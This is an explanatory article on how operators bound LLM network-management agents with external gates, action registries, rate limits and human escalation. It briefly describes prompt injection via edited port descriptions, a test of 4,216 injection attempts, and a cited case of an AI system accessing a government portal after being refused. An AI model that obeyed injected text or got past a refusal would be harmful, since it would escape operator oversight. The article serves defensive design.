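# Behavioural bounds and human escalation for AI agents that manage networks

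## What a network management agent does and why it needs bounds

A network management agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that observes a telecommunications, cloud or enterprise network and proposes or makes changes to it. Operators, the organisations that run these networks and are accountable for them, give agents work that engineers and scripts used to do, such as reading alarms, tracing a fault to its cause and choosing a repair. A mistaken repair can cut off customers, so the operator sets behavioural bounds, which are enforceable limits on what the agent may do, to which equipment, how often, when and under what conditions.

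### How a network is managed

A network consists of devices joined by links. Routers and switches forward data between sites, firewalls discard unwanted traffic, and in a mobile network base stations connect phones by radio. Data travels in packets, small units that each carry a destination address. Every device has a configuration, a set of instructions that determines, among other things, its addresses, which of its ports are on and which traffic it drops. Changing one line can alter the device's behaviour within seconds, sometimes for every customer connected through it.

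Routing finds a path for each packet. Neighbouring routers exchange messages about the destinations they can reach, and each router computes a forwarding table from those messages. Engineers influence the choice of path by giving each link a weight, since traffic takes the path with the lowest total weight. When a link fails outright, the routers recompute their tables without human help. Engineers often deal with subtler faults, such as a link that stays up but corrupts one packet in a thousand, or a valid configuration that doesn't do what was intended.

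Devices report their condition through telemetry, a stream of packet counts, error counts, temperatures, log messages and alarms. They send telemetry and receive new configuration over the management plane, the interfaces and connections through which people and software configure and monitor equipment, as distinct from those that carry customers' traffic. *Agentic AI Architectural Principles for Autonomous Computer Networks* (Jadoon, Robitzsch and Bernardos, 2026) lists the interfaces an agent can use here. They include NETCONF and RESTCONF, two protocols that software uses to read and write configuration, and YANG, a language that describes the configuration data. In the paper's design, the agent calls these interfaces as tools, and the protocols that move packets stay as they are. The language model therefore never forwards packets. It affects traffic through tool calls, which other software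 can stop.

### One fault, from alarm to repair

For example, two data centres might be joined by a direct link and a longer backup path, each with a capacity of 100 gigabits per second. The direct link is carrying 60 gigabits per second and the backup 30 when an optical component on the direct link starts to fail.

The monitoring system detects the fault when the link's error counter climbs, and it raises an alarm. To diagnose the fault, the agent checks the counters at both ends, the incoming light level and the log of recent configuration changes. The configuration hasn't changed and the light has weakened, which points to the hardware. Before changing anything, the agent states a proposed action, which is one specific change described by an action type, a target and parameters. Here the action type is "set link cost", the target is the direct link, and the parameter is a cost high enough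 to push traffic onto the backup.

Software outside the AI model then checks whether the agent may change costs on this link at all, whether the two sites would stay connected, and whether the backup could take the load. The backup is carrying 30 and would gain 60, for a total of 90, which fits. If the agent had relied on an hour-old reading while the backup was actually carrying 50, the total would have been 110, and the repair would have done more damage than the fault. If the proposal passes, software executes it by writing the new cost over the management plane. Verification uses fresh telemetry to confirm that the traffic has moved, that customers no longer see errors, and that the backup is below its limit. If any of this fails, rollback restores the configuration or state recorded before the action.

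Diagnosing a real fault can involve several agents. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a report from an alliance of mobile operators, traces a fault that begins with a customer's complaint. A supervising agent hands the investigation to an agent for the radio access network (the base stations and antennas), which hands part of it to a sub-agent. The radio agent reports a probable cause with limited confidence, so the supervising agent also consults an agent for the core network, the central systems that admit users and route their sessions. If the two agents name different causes and propose conflicting repairs, the supervising agent has to reconcile them, and a technician may still have to drive to the site. Agents carry out some repairs automatically and bring in a person for high-risk steps. However many agents take part, the operator remains "accountable for all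 actions initiated by agents".

### From fixed scripts to agents

Engineers automated parts of this loop long before language models existed. For example, a script might raise the failing link's cost to 1,000 if its error rate stays above a threshold for five minutes. An engineer can read that script, test it in a laboratory and list everything it will do. It can still cause an outage by overloading the backup path if its author did not include a capacity test. It also cannot handle a fault its author did not foresee. When that happens, according to NGMN, staff reassess the situation, modify the workflow or write more scripts. Most existing automation also covers a single part of the network, so staff have to pass a fault that spans several parts from team to team by hand.

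An agent receives a set of tools and a goal, such as restoring clean connectivity between the two sites. It might raise the link's routing metric, or propose moving only the largest customer's traffic, restarting the card that holds the faulty component, or relaxing a filter on a third router to open another path. Nobody listed those responses to this fault in advance. An operator can and should restrict the agent to a short list of action types, but the agent still chooses the targets, values and order, and there are soon more combinations than a team could test one by one.

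TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), from the telecom industry's main association for this work, similarly distinguishes automation, which relies on predefined rules, from autonomy, which involves systems that make independent decisions. Ericsson and the Australian operator Telstra are working on the same transition, which RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson and Telstra put intent and knowledge at the center* (2026) describes as a shift from workflows that people define to systems that plan, validate and execute network changes.

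Networks that use agents keep their older controllers. Some radio controllers adjust the network every ten milliseconds to one second, and operators need them to be stable and predictable. NGMN expects agents to reason on a slower timescale and to call these controllers as tools with a limited, already tested scope.

One difficulty with the agent's freedom is that its reasoning is opaque. Wu (2026) discusses this in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises the Internet's protocols. Wu observes that agents delegate planning to language models and that operators can see little of how a model reaches a decision. An engineer can read a script to see which rule will fire, but an agent's explanation is text that the model produced, and it may not match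 what drove the choice.

The other difficulty is that some actions are hard to reverse. Setting a link's cost back to its old value takes seconds, though it doesn't restore the calls that dropped in the meantime. Erasing the only copy of a device's configuration is harder to reverse. A change that cuts the management plane's own connection to a remote router is also harder to reverse, because the command that would undo it can no longer reach the device and someone has to travel there. Wu lists rollback, interrupting a running agent and escalating to a human among the oversight capabilities that remain highly immature.

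Engineers could catch a bad plan before it ran if they could read the agent's reasoning reliably, or repair the damage afterward if every action were reversible. When the reasoning is opaque and the action is irreversible, the remaining safeguard is to check the action itself against the bounds and the state of the network before the agent carries it out.

### Permit, block and escalate

The gate makes that judgement. It is software outside the AI model that tests every proposed action against the bounds, and the agent cannot bypass it. The gate can permit an action, block it, or escalate it by holding it for a reviewer, a person with authority to approve, reject or modify it. It permits the cost change that leaves the backup at 90 per cent of its capacity, and blocks an edit to a firewall that the operator has placed off limits. It might escalate the restart of a card that also serves forty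 business customers, since the restart could be the right repair but will certainly interrupt their service.

With only permit and block, an operator would have to forbid every risky repair, including those it badly needs in the middle of the night, or let them all run unexamined. Escalating everything also fails because agents work faster than people, and Wu argues that the volume and pace of events make constant reliance on human escalation impractical. The gate's value depends on escalating only the cases where human judgement changes the result.

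Network engineers worked out the basic structure of such a gate 25 years ago. Westerinen (2001), in *Terminology for Policy-Based Management*, an IETF glossary (RFC 3198), separates the policy decision point, which makes decisions, from the policy enforcement point, which enforces them. The glossary also defines "outsourced policy", in which the enforcing device queries another component about a specific event and acts on the answer.

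For an agent, the enforcement point sits on the only path to the equipment and holds the credentials that the equipment accepts. The decision point reads the operator's bounds and returns permit, block or escalate. The agent is separate from both, and the glossary calls it a subject, an entity that originates a request and may or may not have authority for it. This separation lets the operator tighten a rule in one place for every enforcement point, and a confused or manipulated agent cannot rewrite the rule that restrains it. However, the agent can bypass the enforcement point if it also holds a password that works directly on the routers.

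A gate acts before a change, but operators also need a way to act on an agent that is already running. Wu distinguishes control, which sets a "deterministic operational boundary for the agent before execution", from intervention, a reactive, emergency step that blocks a harmful decision or takes over from an agent that has broken its limits, failed or begun to behave abnormally. For example, a rule that lets the agent alter costs on only two named links is control. Suspending its credentials after it has changed the same link cost five times in ten minutes, with traffic swinging back and forth between paths, is intervention.

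Wu also argues in the draft that predefined, deterministic rules cannot reliably constrain an agent, which seems to conflict with his case for control as he defines it. The argument makes most sense for filters on a model's input and output text, since nobody can predict how an agent will reason. Elsewhere the draft places the critical boundary where a tool call reaches a live system, and a rule there can be exact regardless of how the agent reached that point. But several changes that each pass such a rule can still add up to a bad state, so an operator that has written good bounds still needs a way to intervene.

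### Levels of autonomy

The telecom industry measures network automation on a six-level scale from TM Forum, from Level 0, where people do everything except some monitoring, to Level 5, where the system runs itself across all services and domains. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* lists the five tasks TM Forum scores at each level: awareness (noticing events), analysis (finding their cause), decision (choosing a response), execution (carrying it out) and intent (setting the goal that the other four serve). The mobile standards body 3GPP has a similar scheme, described in iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, that assigns each task to people, the system or both. The table combines TM Forum's descriptions with the columns for execution and decision.

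| Level | TM Forum's name | What the system does | Who executes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operations | Assists with monitoring | People | People |
| 1 | Assisted operations | Runs specific repetitive subtasks | People and system | People |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Closes the loop for certain units under fixed rules | System | People |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Adjusts itself in certain domains under programmable policies | System | People and system |
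| 4 | High autonomy | Decides across domains, using prediction and learning | System | System |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Runs every service and domain through the whole lifecycle | System | System |

A Level 2 network can change its own configuration, but people chose the rules that trigger each change. Bounds become urgent in the step from Level 3 to Level 4, because the system then takes over the decision as well. People still help set the goal at Level 4, and the system sets its own only at Level 5.

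A level also applies to a single scenario, meaning one operational task in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio access network. An operator can be at Level 4 in that scenario and at Level 2 in another. The scale measures who does the work, not how much harm an action could do, so a Level 4 rating doesn't show whether an agent should be free to restart a core router.

### Where operators stand in late 2026

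Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports on a TM Forum survey, published in March 2026, of 125 people at 80 companies. About 21 per cent said their company was at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19 per cent a year earlier, and TM Forum put most operators between Levels 2 and 3. An Accenture study cited in the same article found 79 per cent still at Level 0 or 1. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and TM Forum concluded that its tool for scoring levels is excessively subjective. The actions of particular agents on particular networks are better evidence than an operator's overall level.

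Most network management agents analyse and recommend. In *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Pearce (2026) wrote in November that operators are deploying agents to analyse network data, identify faults and recommend actions, while having them act without human intervention remains a longer-term ambition. Okeleke, an analyst at the research firm Analysys Mason, tracked more than 46 operator projects for *Agentic AI in telecoms* (2026) and found that most operators are still running pilots. By March, the Japanese operator SoftBank had built a platform of coordinated agents and begun verification for its base stations, according to TeckNexus' *Intelligence Journeys* (2026).

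A smaller group of operators has systems that make network changes themselves. Telefónica's Brazilian company Vivo runs a closed loop that joins detection, alarm correlation, diagnosis, remediation and verification, which the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog contrasts with adding an AI assistant to an existing way of working. China Mobile rates its own network operations centres at Level 4. According to Fierce Network, it reports cutting back-office staffing for operations and maintenance by more than 30 per cent and average repair time by 30 per cent. T-Mobile US made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026 that cut power to more than a million customers. The company credits its "autonomous network", but it is unclear how much of the work was done by language-model agents and how much by older optimisation software.

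It is less clear whether Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, an agent system for the radio network, makes changes itself. Google Cloud, the operator's technology partner, reports a 95 per cent reduction in the time taken to manage network events, according to TeckNexus. Faster diagnosis alone could explain that reduction, with engineers still making every change.

Counts of deployment differ just as widely, mostly because they count different things. PYMNTS's *More Than Half of Telecoms Run AI Agents in Production* covers a Google Cloud survey that suggests mass adoption. TelecomTV's *New report identifies the AI-native telco frontrunners* (2026) describes a stricter index of 56 operators, which records a deployment only where the operator has published evidence that it is running. *Deploying agentic AI in live networks* (Pearce, 2026) reports that this index found few genuinely agentic systems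 in production. Both results can be right. STL Partners' *Agentic AI in telecoms* finds live agents in areas such as billing and field maintenance, which do not involve running the network in real time. Vivo's closed loop looks like an exception.

TM Forum's *Autonomy fails without trust* reports that many deployments stall at Level 3 because agents from different vendors cannot reliably coordinate work or follow the operator's own processes. Another obstacle, according to Pearce, is that operators may be unable to show what an agent did, why, or whether it stayed within its limits. He cites a recent case outside telecoms in which an AI system got into an Australian government portal after its first request was refused.

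In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Orange's Philippe Ensarguet describes a gradual progression: agents first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within defined boundaries, and eventually coordinate operations across domains, with the operator earning trust at each step. On the evidence above, most of the industry is at the recommending stage, and a few operators have begun to let agents act. TeckNexus' *AI Agents in Telecom* tracked 50 operators and found that all of them, including those whose agents handle routine work alone, have a person review exceptions and non-routine decisions before they are carried out. Each of those operators has therefore had to decide what counts as routine.

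## Writing the bounds

Deciding what counts as routine only helps if the operator writes it down in a form the gate can test. Usable bounds refer to things software can look up, such as whether an action type is on a list, whether a number falls within a range and what time it is, rather than whether a change is "safe".

Smith and Pai (2026), who work for the networking software company Arrcus, give a fairly full set of bounds in *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management*. The bounds are for systems that consult a language model and can then change a router or switch without asking a person each time. Every proposal from the model goes through what they call a safety guardrails layer, which serves as the gate.

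Smith and Pai sent their document to the IETF in March 2026 as an individual draft. It is not a standard, and no IETF working group has adopted it. It was due to expire on 25 September 2026 unless they revised it, and no second version had appeared by the end of August, so it has probably lapsed. They say their rules come from experience on production networks but publish no measurements, so their numbers are best read as starting points.

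### Actions and targets

The bounds begin with the action registry, a fixed catalogue of the actions the agent can request. Developers write the registry, and each entry gives the action's parameters, its risk level and whether it is reversible. The operator picks an allow list from the registry for each deployment. The gate accepts an action only if it is in both the registry and the allow list. The software discards any proposed action that has no registry entry, and it never adds an entry at the model's suggestion.

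The operator can also keep a block list, which overrides the allow list. The block list is useful when different people maintain the two lists, even though the gate already refuses anything the allow list leaves out. If a security team wants to stop all agents from shutting down ports, it can block that action once, without finding and correcting every local allow list.

A permitted action can still do great harm on the wrong equipment, so Smith and Pai add protected targets, which the agent may never change. These are management interfaces, loopback interfaces (virtual ports that stay up when a physical port fails and whose addresses identify a router) and anything else the operator lists. The software recognises the first two by looking for names that contain "mgmt", "management" or "loopback", or that start with "lo".

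Name patterns can misidentify ports. A port that staff have labelled "London-2" starts with "lo", so the gate would refuse to touch it, which is a nuisance but does no damage. Missing a port that needs protection is worse. Some routers at small sites have no separate management port, and staff reach them over an ordinary link whose name matches no pattern. Smith and Pai therefore forbid relying on patterns alone and require the operator to list such links by exact name. The gate refuses to touch anything that matches a pattern or a listed name, however severe the fault and whatever the model recommends.

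Each action must also have a single target, meaning one interface, one neighbouring router or one instance of a routing protocol. The gate rejects wildcards such as "all neighbours". This reduces the blast radius (the devices, services and customers an action could affect if it went wrong) and leaves only one thing to restore. But the rule limits only the configuration an action changes, and the effects can spread much further. For example, raising the routing metric of one link can shift traffic on a dozen others.

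### Values, rates and times

Parameter ranges limit the values an agent can set in an action. Smith and Pai's main example is the link cost in OSPF, a common routing protocol. They let the agent set any cost from 1 to 65534, but recommend that a person approve the one remaining value, 65535, which has a special meaning in the protocol.

That range blocks malformed values more reliably than dangerous ones. It would allow a cost of 1 on a low-capacity backup link, which could draw in most of a region's traffic. An operator whose links normally have costs between 10 and 100 could set a much narrower range. Smith and Pai provide another safeguard in the draft's defaults by rating changes to routing costs as high-risk. Such changes wait for human approval unless the operator decides otherwise.

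Rate limits restrict how often the agent acts. The operator can set them lower than the defaults, and should not go above the maximums.

| Limit | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per hour, all targets together | 5 | 20 |
| Changes per target in 24 hours | 3 | 5 |
| Irreversible changes per target in 24 hours | 1 | 2 |
| Queries to the model per hour | 20 | 60 |
| Retries on one fault before escalation | 3 | 5 |

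A rate limit caps the damage from mistakes that nobody foresaw. An agent that keeps raising and lowering a link's cost has to stop after the third change, whatever its reason. The gate counts changes from the timestamps in its permanent log, because a count held in memory would reset whenever the software restarted.

These limits apply to each agent separately, and in the draft an agent normally manages only the device it runs on. If 200 routers each ran one agent, the agents could make 1,000 changes an hour in total without any of them exceeding its limit of five. A faulty software release that affected all the routers at once could cause this, so the operator also needs a limit for the whole network, which the draft lacks.

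The draft has no time windows either. An operator can pause the agent by hand during maintenance, and the agent must make no changes during a "convergence event", when routers are recalculating their paths. The software infers such an event from two or more critical routing alarms in the same round of measurements.

### The ten prohibitions

Smith and Pai add ten prohibitions that no configuration setting, emergency or operator override can lift. Six protect the device. The agent may never delete a section of configuration, modify routing policy, change the number that identifies the network to its neighbours, shut down all interfaces at once, alter the configuration of management access, or disable or modify the checks on who may log in and what they may do. The other four restrict the agent's conduct. It may not modify its own rules, run arbitrary commands, send configuration, passwords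 or network maps to unapproved outside services, or operate without a working log.

Some of these prohibitions repeat earlier rules. For example, the single-target rule already stops the agent from shutting down every interface in one action. The overlap is useful. Smith and Pai want several independent mechanisms to enforce each prohibition, so that one bug doesn't disable it.

The other bounds depend most on the ban on arbitrary commands, because a single registry entry that accepted any command line would allow nearly everything they exclude. The rules are absolute, so the agent cannot fix faults that lie in the forbidden areas. If a mistake in routing policy is causing an outage, the agent can report it, but a person has to correct it outside the agent.

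### What the ICON requirements add

*Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents* (Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Wu's problem statement, lists what an operator must be able to set but gives no values. Its architecture is called ICON, for intervention, control and observability. It too is an individual draft, and the agenda for the IETF operations working group's meeting on 20 July (IETF, 2026) includes neither proposal.

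The first version, from early July, has six control requirements, CTL-1 to CTL-6. A revision on 19 July dropped one and renumbered most of the others. The table compares the requirements with Smith and Pai's rules.

| Requirement | July revision | What the framework must support | Nearest rule in Smith and Pai |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL-1, access and permission | CTL-3 | Limits by area, device, protocol, tool and individual configuration node | Registry, allow and block lists, one device per agent |
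| CTL-2, intent validation | CTL-1 | A check that the generated configuration matches the goal people set | None; the agent responds to faults |
| CTL-3, time and data validity | CTL-2 | Maintenance windows, and fresh, intact data | Manual pause; fresh data for the check after a change |
| CTL-4, approval | CTL-4 | Human approval for designated operations | Human approval above a risk level |
| CTL-5, failure and liveness | Dropped | Fallback behaviour after failures, and regular status reports | No changes while any component has failed |
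| CTL-6, dynamic adaptation | CTL-5 | Rules across several agents, and bounds that change with the network's state | No changes during convergence events |

Maintenance windows and data freshness are the most useful additions for a link-repair agent. A freshness rule would exclude the hour-old reading in the earlier example. But Ma and colleagues make the agent responsible for validating the data, so a confused agent would be checking its own work.

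Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, make the safer assumption that an agent may carry out tasks but should not be trusted to judge whether it is complying with policy. Their design is not specific to networks, but an operator who followed it would put the freshness test in the gate, which can read the telemetry's timestamp directly.

### Limits on the device itself

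CTL-1 calls for control over individual configuration nodes, for which the IETF already has a standard. *Network Configuration Access Control Model* (RFC 8341; Bierman and Bjorklund, 2018) defines rules that a device applies to NETCONF or RESTCONF requests. YANG arranges a device's configuration as a tree in which every setting is a node with its own path, like a file inside nested folders. A rule for a node specifies a group of users, a path and some operations (create, read, update, delete or execute), and either permits or denies those operations.

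To restrict an agent, the operator creates a group containing only the account that makes the agent's changes. One rule then permits that group to read and update the cost setting of one named interface. Bierman and Bjorklund give a similar example in which two groups of users can alter an interface called "dummy" but cannot create or delete it. A permission on a path covers everything beneath it, so the operator should choose the lowest path that gives the agent the access it needs.

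The device checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches, so a broad permission placed above a narrow denial overrides it. If no rule matches, the standard's defaults deny writes but permit reads and most operations. A restart may be an operation rather than a configuration write, so the agent could run it without a rule permitting it, unless the vendor has marked it as sensitive. The operator can prevent this by adding a last rule that denies the group everything not permitted above.

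These rules have no field for a value, a rate or a time of day, so they can confine an agent to one link's cost but can't stop it from setting that cost to 1 or changing it forty times in a morning. If a permitted edit causes the device to create or delete other settings automatically, the rules don't require the group to have rights over those settings. An emergency recovery session bypasses every rule, so the agent must never have access to one. The standard works best as a second barrier behind the gate. If a bug in the gate lets through an edit to a firewall, the device still rejects it.

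### A complete set of bounds

Suppose an operator wants an agent to repair links in a region with 12 routers and 20 links between them. The region includes the two data centres described earlier, with their direct link and backup path. The agent's bounds might look like this.

| Kind of bound | Rule |
|---|---|
| Equipment | The 20 links between the region's 12 routers |
| Permitted actions | Clear error counters, set link cost, turn a port on or off |
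| Needs a reviewer | Restart a card, or try again after three failed attempts on one fault |
| Blocked actions | Restart a router |
| Protected targets | Management and loopback interfaces, customers' ports, the management link to the Northport site |
| Targets per action | One link |
| Parameters | Cost from 10 to 2,000; port state only to the opposite of its present state |
| Rates | 5 changes an hour across the region, 3 a day per link, 1 a day per link if irreversible |
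| Times | Ports only between 01:00 and 05:00, other actions at any hour, nothing during a change freeze |
| Conditions | Telemetry under 60 seconds old, all sites still connected, no link above 90 per cent of capacity afterwards, no convergence event |
| Prohibitions | Smith and Pai's ten |

Clearing counters falls under the limit for irreversible actions, because nobody can restore the old counts. Those counts may also be the best evidence of when a fault began.

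The entry for link cost differs from Smith and Pai's rule of one interface per action. In OSPF, each end of a link has its own cost, which affects only the traffic leaving that end. Under their rule, moving all traffic off a failing link takes two actions on two routers, and after the first action, traffic in one direction still uses the link. This operator's developers have written a single registry entry that sets the cost at both ends, so the bound is one link per action.

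The first proposal arrives at 14:10, when the direct link begins to corrupt packets and the agent asks to set the link's cost to 1,000. The action is in the registry and on the allow list, and nobody has blocked it. The link belongs to the region and isn't protected. The value is within the range, and cost changes have no time restriction. The agent has made two changes in the past hour and none to this link today. The telemetry is 20 seconds old and the network is otherwise calm. The change would bring the backup path to exactly 90 per cent of its capacity, so the gate permits it, though it would have refused if the backup had carried one more gigabit per second.

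The second proposal comes at 02:30 the next morning. One of Northport's two links is logging errors, and the agent asks to turn off the port at Northport's end because a reset might clear them. The action is permitted, the port is on and would go off, the hour is within the window and the rates are fine. Customers would keep their service over the other link, but its filters drop management connections, so turning off the port would cut staff and software off from Northport's router.

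The gate blocks the proposal only because an engineer put that link on the protected list. The port's name, et-0/0/4, matches none of the patterns, and the action passes every other test in the table. Much of the work of writing bounds is finding links like this one before the agent proposes an action on them.

### Why instructions to the model are not bounds

An operator could paste the whole table into the model's instructions. Smith and Pai require a summary of the limits there, so that the model wastes less time on proposals the gate will reject and can explain which limit prevents it from acting when it recommends calling a person. They still require the software to test every proposal independently, whatever the model has been told.

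Instructions make forbidden proposals less likely but not impossible. If a model overlooked the protected list once in a thousand proposals, an agent making five proposals an hour would ask to change a protected target about once every eight days. That error rate would be good for an assistant whose work a person checks, but too high for software with direct access to a network.

The model's input also contains text from the network, such as log messages and port descriptions, alongside the instructions. An attacker who can edit a port description can use it to tell the model that the limits no longer apply, a technique known as prompt injection. Smith and Pai recommend cleaning such text before the model reads it, but they rely on the gate to refuse whatever a manipulated model proposes. The gate compares fields with lists and numbers, so persuasive text has no effect on the comparison.

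Some bounds also depend on facts that a model may not have. For example, applying a limit of three changes a day requires a count of the changes already made that day, and the log is a better source for that than the model's memory. Keeping the bounds outside the model also lets the operator replace the model without rewriting them.

### Can fixed rules contain an unpredictable agent?

Wu doubts predefined rules, and Ma and colleagues extend those doubts to allow lists and block lists. They argue that such lists assume people can define every way an agent might fail, and that an agent may take a novel action that falls outside the rules and damages the network.

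The objection is strong against block lists because whoever writes one has to think of each harmful action in advance, and the agent can do anything the author missed. With a closed registry, the author lists what the agent may request, and any other request fails, even if nobody predicted it.

*Unexpressible, Not Filtered* (2026) presents a general framework for AI agents built on this idea. The agent can only express an intention using operations that the target system has declared, so it cannot request any others. In a test with two models and 4,216 attempted prompt injections, no unauthorised change got through, and the agents completed all their legitimate tasks. This is good evidence that a closed interface stops undeclared operations, but the test did not measure how often agents misuse declared ones.

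The reply also depends on narrow entries. "Set link cost between 10 and 2,000" restricts the agent, while "edit configuration" leaves it almost as free as a command line would. Even a narrow entry can allow a bad decision. Kaul and colleagues describe actions that fall within an agent's authority but violate its owner's intent. An agent that misreads an alarm and drains a healthy link stays within its bounds but may still harm customers.

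Wu describes a related problem with fixed permissions. Permissions written for a typical task are too tight for an unusual one, which tempts operators to grant more than they should, and permissions written for a complex task are too loose for a simple one. Smith and Pai's limits suit routers, where changes are rare, but would be far too strict for the antenna adjustments that T-Mobile US made in one winter storm. At their maximum rate, a single agent would take 1,500 hours to make the roughly 30,000 adjustments.

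Ma and colleagues propose bounds that adapt to the state of the network, for example by cutting an agent's access from read-write to read-only. Wu describes a more ambitious scheme that sets an agent's access according to a trust score, which rises as the agent follows policy and drops quickly when it breaks a rule.

Loosening the bounds automatically is riskier than tightening them. If software tightens them by mistake, a repair has to wait for a person, but if it loosens them by mistake, the agent gains power when something has already gone wrong. An attacker who can fake the trigger can also obtain that power on demand. A trust score earned on easy, harmless tasks is also a poor guide to how the agent will handle a hard one. A cautious operator could write several fixed sets of bounds in advance, let software switch to a stricter set by itself, and require a person to approve any switch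 to a looser one. The bounds would then adapt, but only among sets that somebody wrote and could test.

Ma and colleagues require limits down to the individual configuration node, so their objection is better read as a warning that a list of permitted actions leaves some failures uncovered than as a case for abandoning fixed rules. The clearest of these failures involve more than one action.

### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

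The region's bounds allowed the agent to drain the direct link at 14:10, and the traffic between the data centres moved to the backup path. Suppose that at 02:00, before anyone has replaced the failing component, a link on the backup path also logs a few errors, and the agent proposes to turn off a port on that link.

The action, the link and the hour are all acceptable, and this is the first change to that link all day. Night traffic is light, about 40 gigabits per second in total. Without the backup, all of it would return to the direct link, which has a high routing cost but is still up and has enough spare capacity. The data centres would stay connected, so the gate permits the change. All traffic between the two sites now crosses the link that the agent emptied twelve hours earlier because it was corrupting packets, and no other path remains.

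A closed registry offers no protection here, since both actions are in it. Rate limits don't help much either, because the two changes are half a day apart and on different links. The operator could add a rule against turning off a port while another link between the same sites has a raised cost. That would prevent this sequence, but the operator would again have to predict failures one by one. A more general bound limits how much of the network the agent may keep away from its normal settings at once, for example to one link between any two sites. The gate then has to keep a record of changes that haven't been reversed, as well as recent ones.

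Wu points out that safeguards for agents usually evaluate one input or output at a time and have no established way to judge a series of them. The problem is worse with several agents, because each can follow its own plan correctly while their combined changes bring the network down. One agent might drain a link to repair it while another, balancing load, shuts down the spare capacity the first needed. Separate bounds for each agent can't rule this out, which is the best argument for the rules in CTL-6 that apply across agents.

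### Single steps or whole plans

Smith and Pai forbid the agent from attempting any repair in which later steps depend on the outcome of earlier ones, such as draining an interface, modifying it and then restoring its traffic. They argue that the agent can't reliably predict how the steps will interact or cope when a sequence fails halfway, so a person should plan and approve such work.

The drawback of the ban is that careful engineering often takes several steps. For example, draining a link before working on it avoids interrupting customers' service. An agent restricted to single steps can only work on the link while it carries traffic or leave the job to a person.

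The ban is also hard to enforce with a gate that checks one action at a time. An agent could drain the interface, treat the result as a new situation, propose the modification, and later propose restoring the traffic. Each proposal would look like a separate repair, and the default limit of three changes a day per target allows all three.

Other designs assume that agents will carry out whole plans. *AI based Network Management Agent(NMA)* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a draft with contributors from China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and ZTE, treats autonomous planning as an ability that Level 4 networks need. Ma and colleagues want a supervisor to be able to undo a single step, a whole task or several related tasks. In one of their examples, a configuration script fails while an agent is adding a device to the network. The supervisor reverses only the script and keeps the software image the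 agent has already downloaded.

*Unexpressible, Not Filtered* describes a way to bound such plans. The agent writes the full sequence in a restricted language, software validates it before anything runs, and the process includes human approval and rollback. Because the gate checks the whole sequence, it can detect that step three will remove the path that step one relied on, which it could not do if actions arrived one at a time. It would still miss the failure at the two data centres, because those two changes belonged to separate repairs. A validated plan can also go wrong when the network responds unexpectedly to the first step, which is the situation Smith and Pai worry about.

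An operator can get some of the benefit of plans without letting the agent compose them. Developers can write "drain, restart port, restore" as one registry entry, with a fixed order, a test after each step and a defined way to back out. The region's link-cost entry similarly sets both ends of a link together. The agent chooses when to use the sequence and on which link, but it can't rearrange the steps. Developers have to write and test each of these entries in advance, so it covers only the repairs they foresaw.

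## Rating actions by the harm they can do and whether they can be undone

The operator has to rate the actions in the registry for harm and reversibility before the gate can separate routine repairs from dangerous ones. Harm is the damage an action could do if it went wrong, and reversibility is whether software can put the network back as it was. Clearing a link's error counters is irreversible but harms no customer, while raising a routing cost is easy to reverse but can overload links across a region. The operator needs to know both properties, but a single scale would have to rank one of these actions above the other, which would hide that one is more harmful and the other is harder to undo.

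### Two ratings for each action

Smith and Pai give every registry entry a risk level. Low-risk actions destroy nothing and have no lasting effect, medium-risk actions cause temporary disruption that the network recovers from, and high-risk actions cause significant disruption or a permanent change of state. By default, the agent may take low-risk and medium-risk actions on its own. For high-risk actions, the software opens a ticket with the proposed action and waits for a person. The table lists their examples alongside a separate judgement of harm and reversibility.

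| Action | Smith and Pai's level | Possible harm | Can software undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear error counters | Low | Loss of evidence about the fault | No |
| Ask a neighbouring router to resend its routes | Low | Brief extra load | Nothing to undo |
| Clear a routing session | Medium | Interrupted traffic until the session re-forms | No, but it usually re-forms by itself |
| Turn a port off | Medium | From nothing to a whole site offline | Yes, if software can still reach the device |
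| Change a routing cost | High | Overload on other links | Yes, in seconds |
| Change the settings for a neighbouring router | High | Lost or misdirected traffic between networks | The settings yes, routes already sent no |

The definition of "high" mixes harm with reversibility, because it refers to both disruption and permanence. A cost change is rated "high" even though it is among the easiest actions in the table to undo.

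The registry also marks each action as reversible or irreversible. When both kinds could address a fault, Smith and Pai want the agent to prefer the reversible one. The agent may take an irreversible action only if the fault is critical, the highest severity, and the software must log a warning and apply the lower daily limit.

The condition about critical faults makes some sense, because when customers have already lost service, waiting does more harm and a mistake can do less further damage. But it suits harmless actions badly. A link that corrupts one packet in a thousand is probably not a critical fault, so the agent couldn't clear its counters, even though the draft's order of preference puts clearing counters second, after raising an alert without changing anything. An operator who rates harm separately can have the software copy the counts to the log and then let the agent clear them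 at any severity. The stricter condition can then apply only to irreversible actions that could hurt customers.

A similar confusion between harm and reversibility appears in *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026), which describes an agent that responds to intrusions on company networks. The paper classes every countermeasure as reversible or irreversible and holds the irreversible ones for a person. It counts severing a live session as reversible, though nobody can resume that session, and disconnecting a computer as irreversible, though someone can reconnect it. A person should probably still decide whether to disconnect a server, because of the harm that could do.

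Their agent must also write a reversal script for every action it proposes. If the model misinterprets the network when choosing an action, it may do so again when writing the script. With a fixed registry, it is safer for developers to write and test each reversal once, as part of the action's entry.

### Working out the blast radius

A risk level assigned to an action type can't account for the action's target. The draft rates turning off a port as medium risk whether the port is a spare or a site's only connection. The blast radius corrects for this, and software has to compute it for each proposal because it changes with the state of the network.

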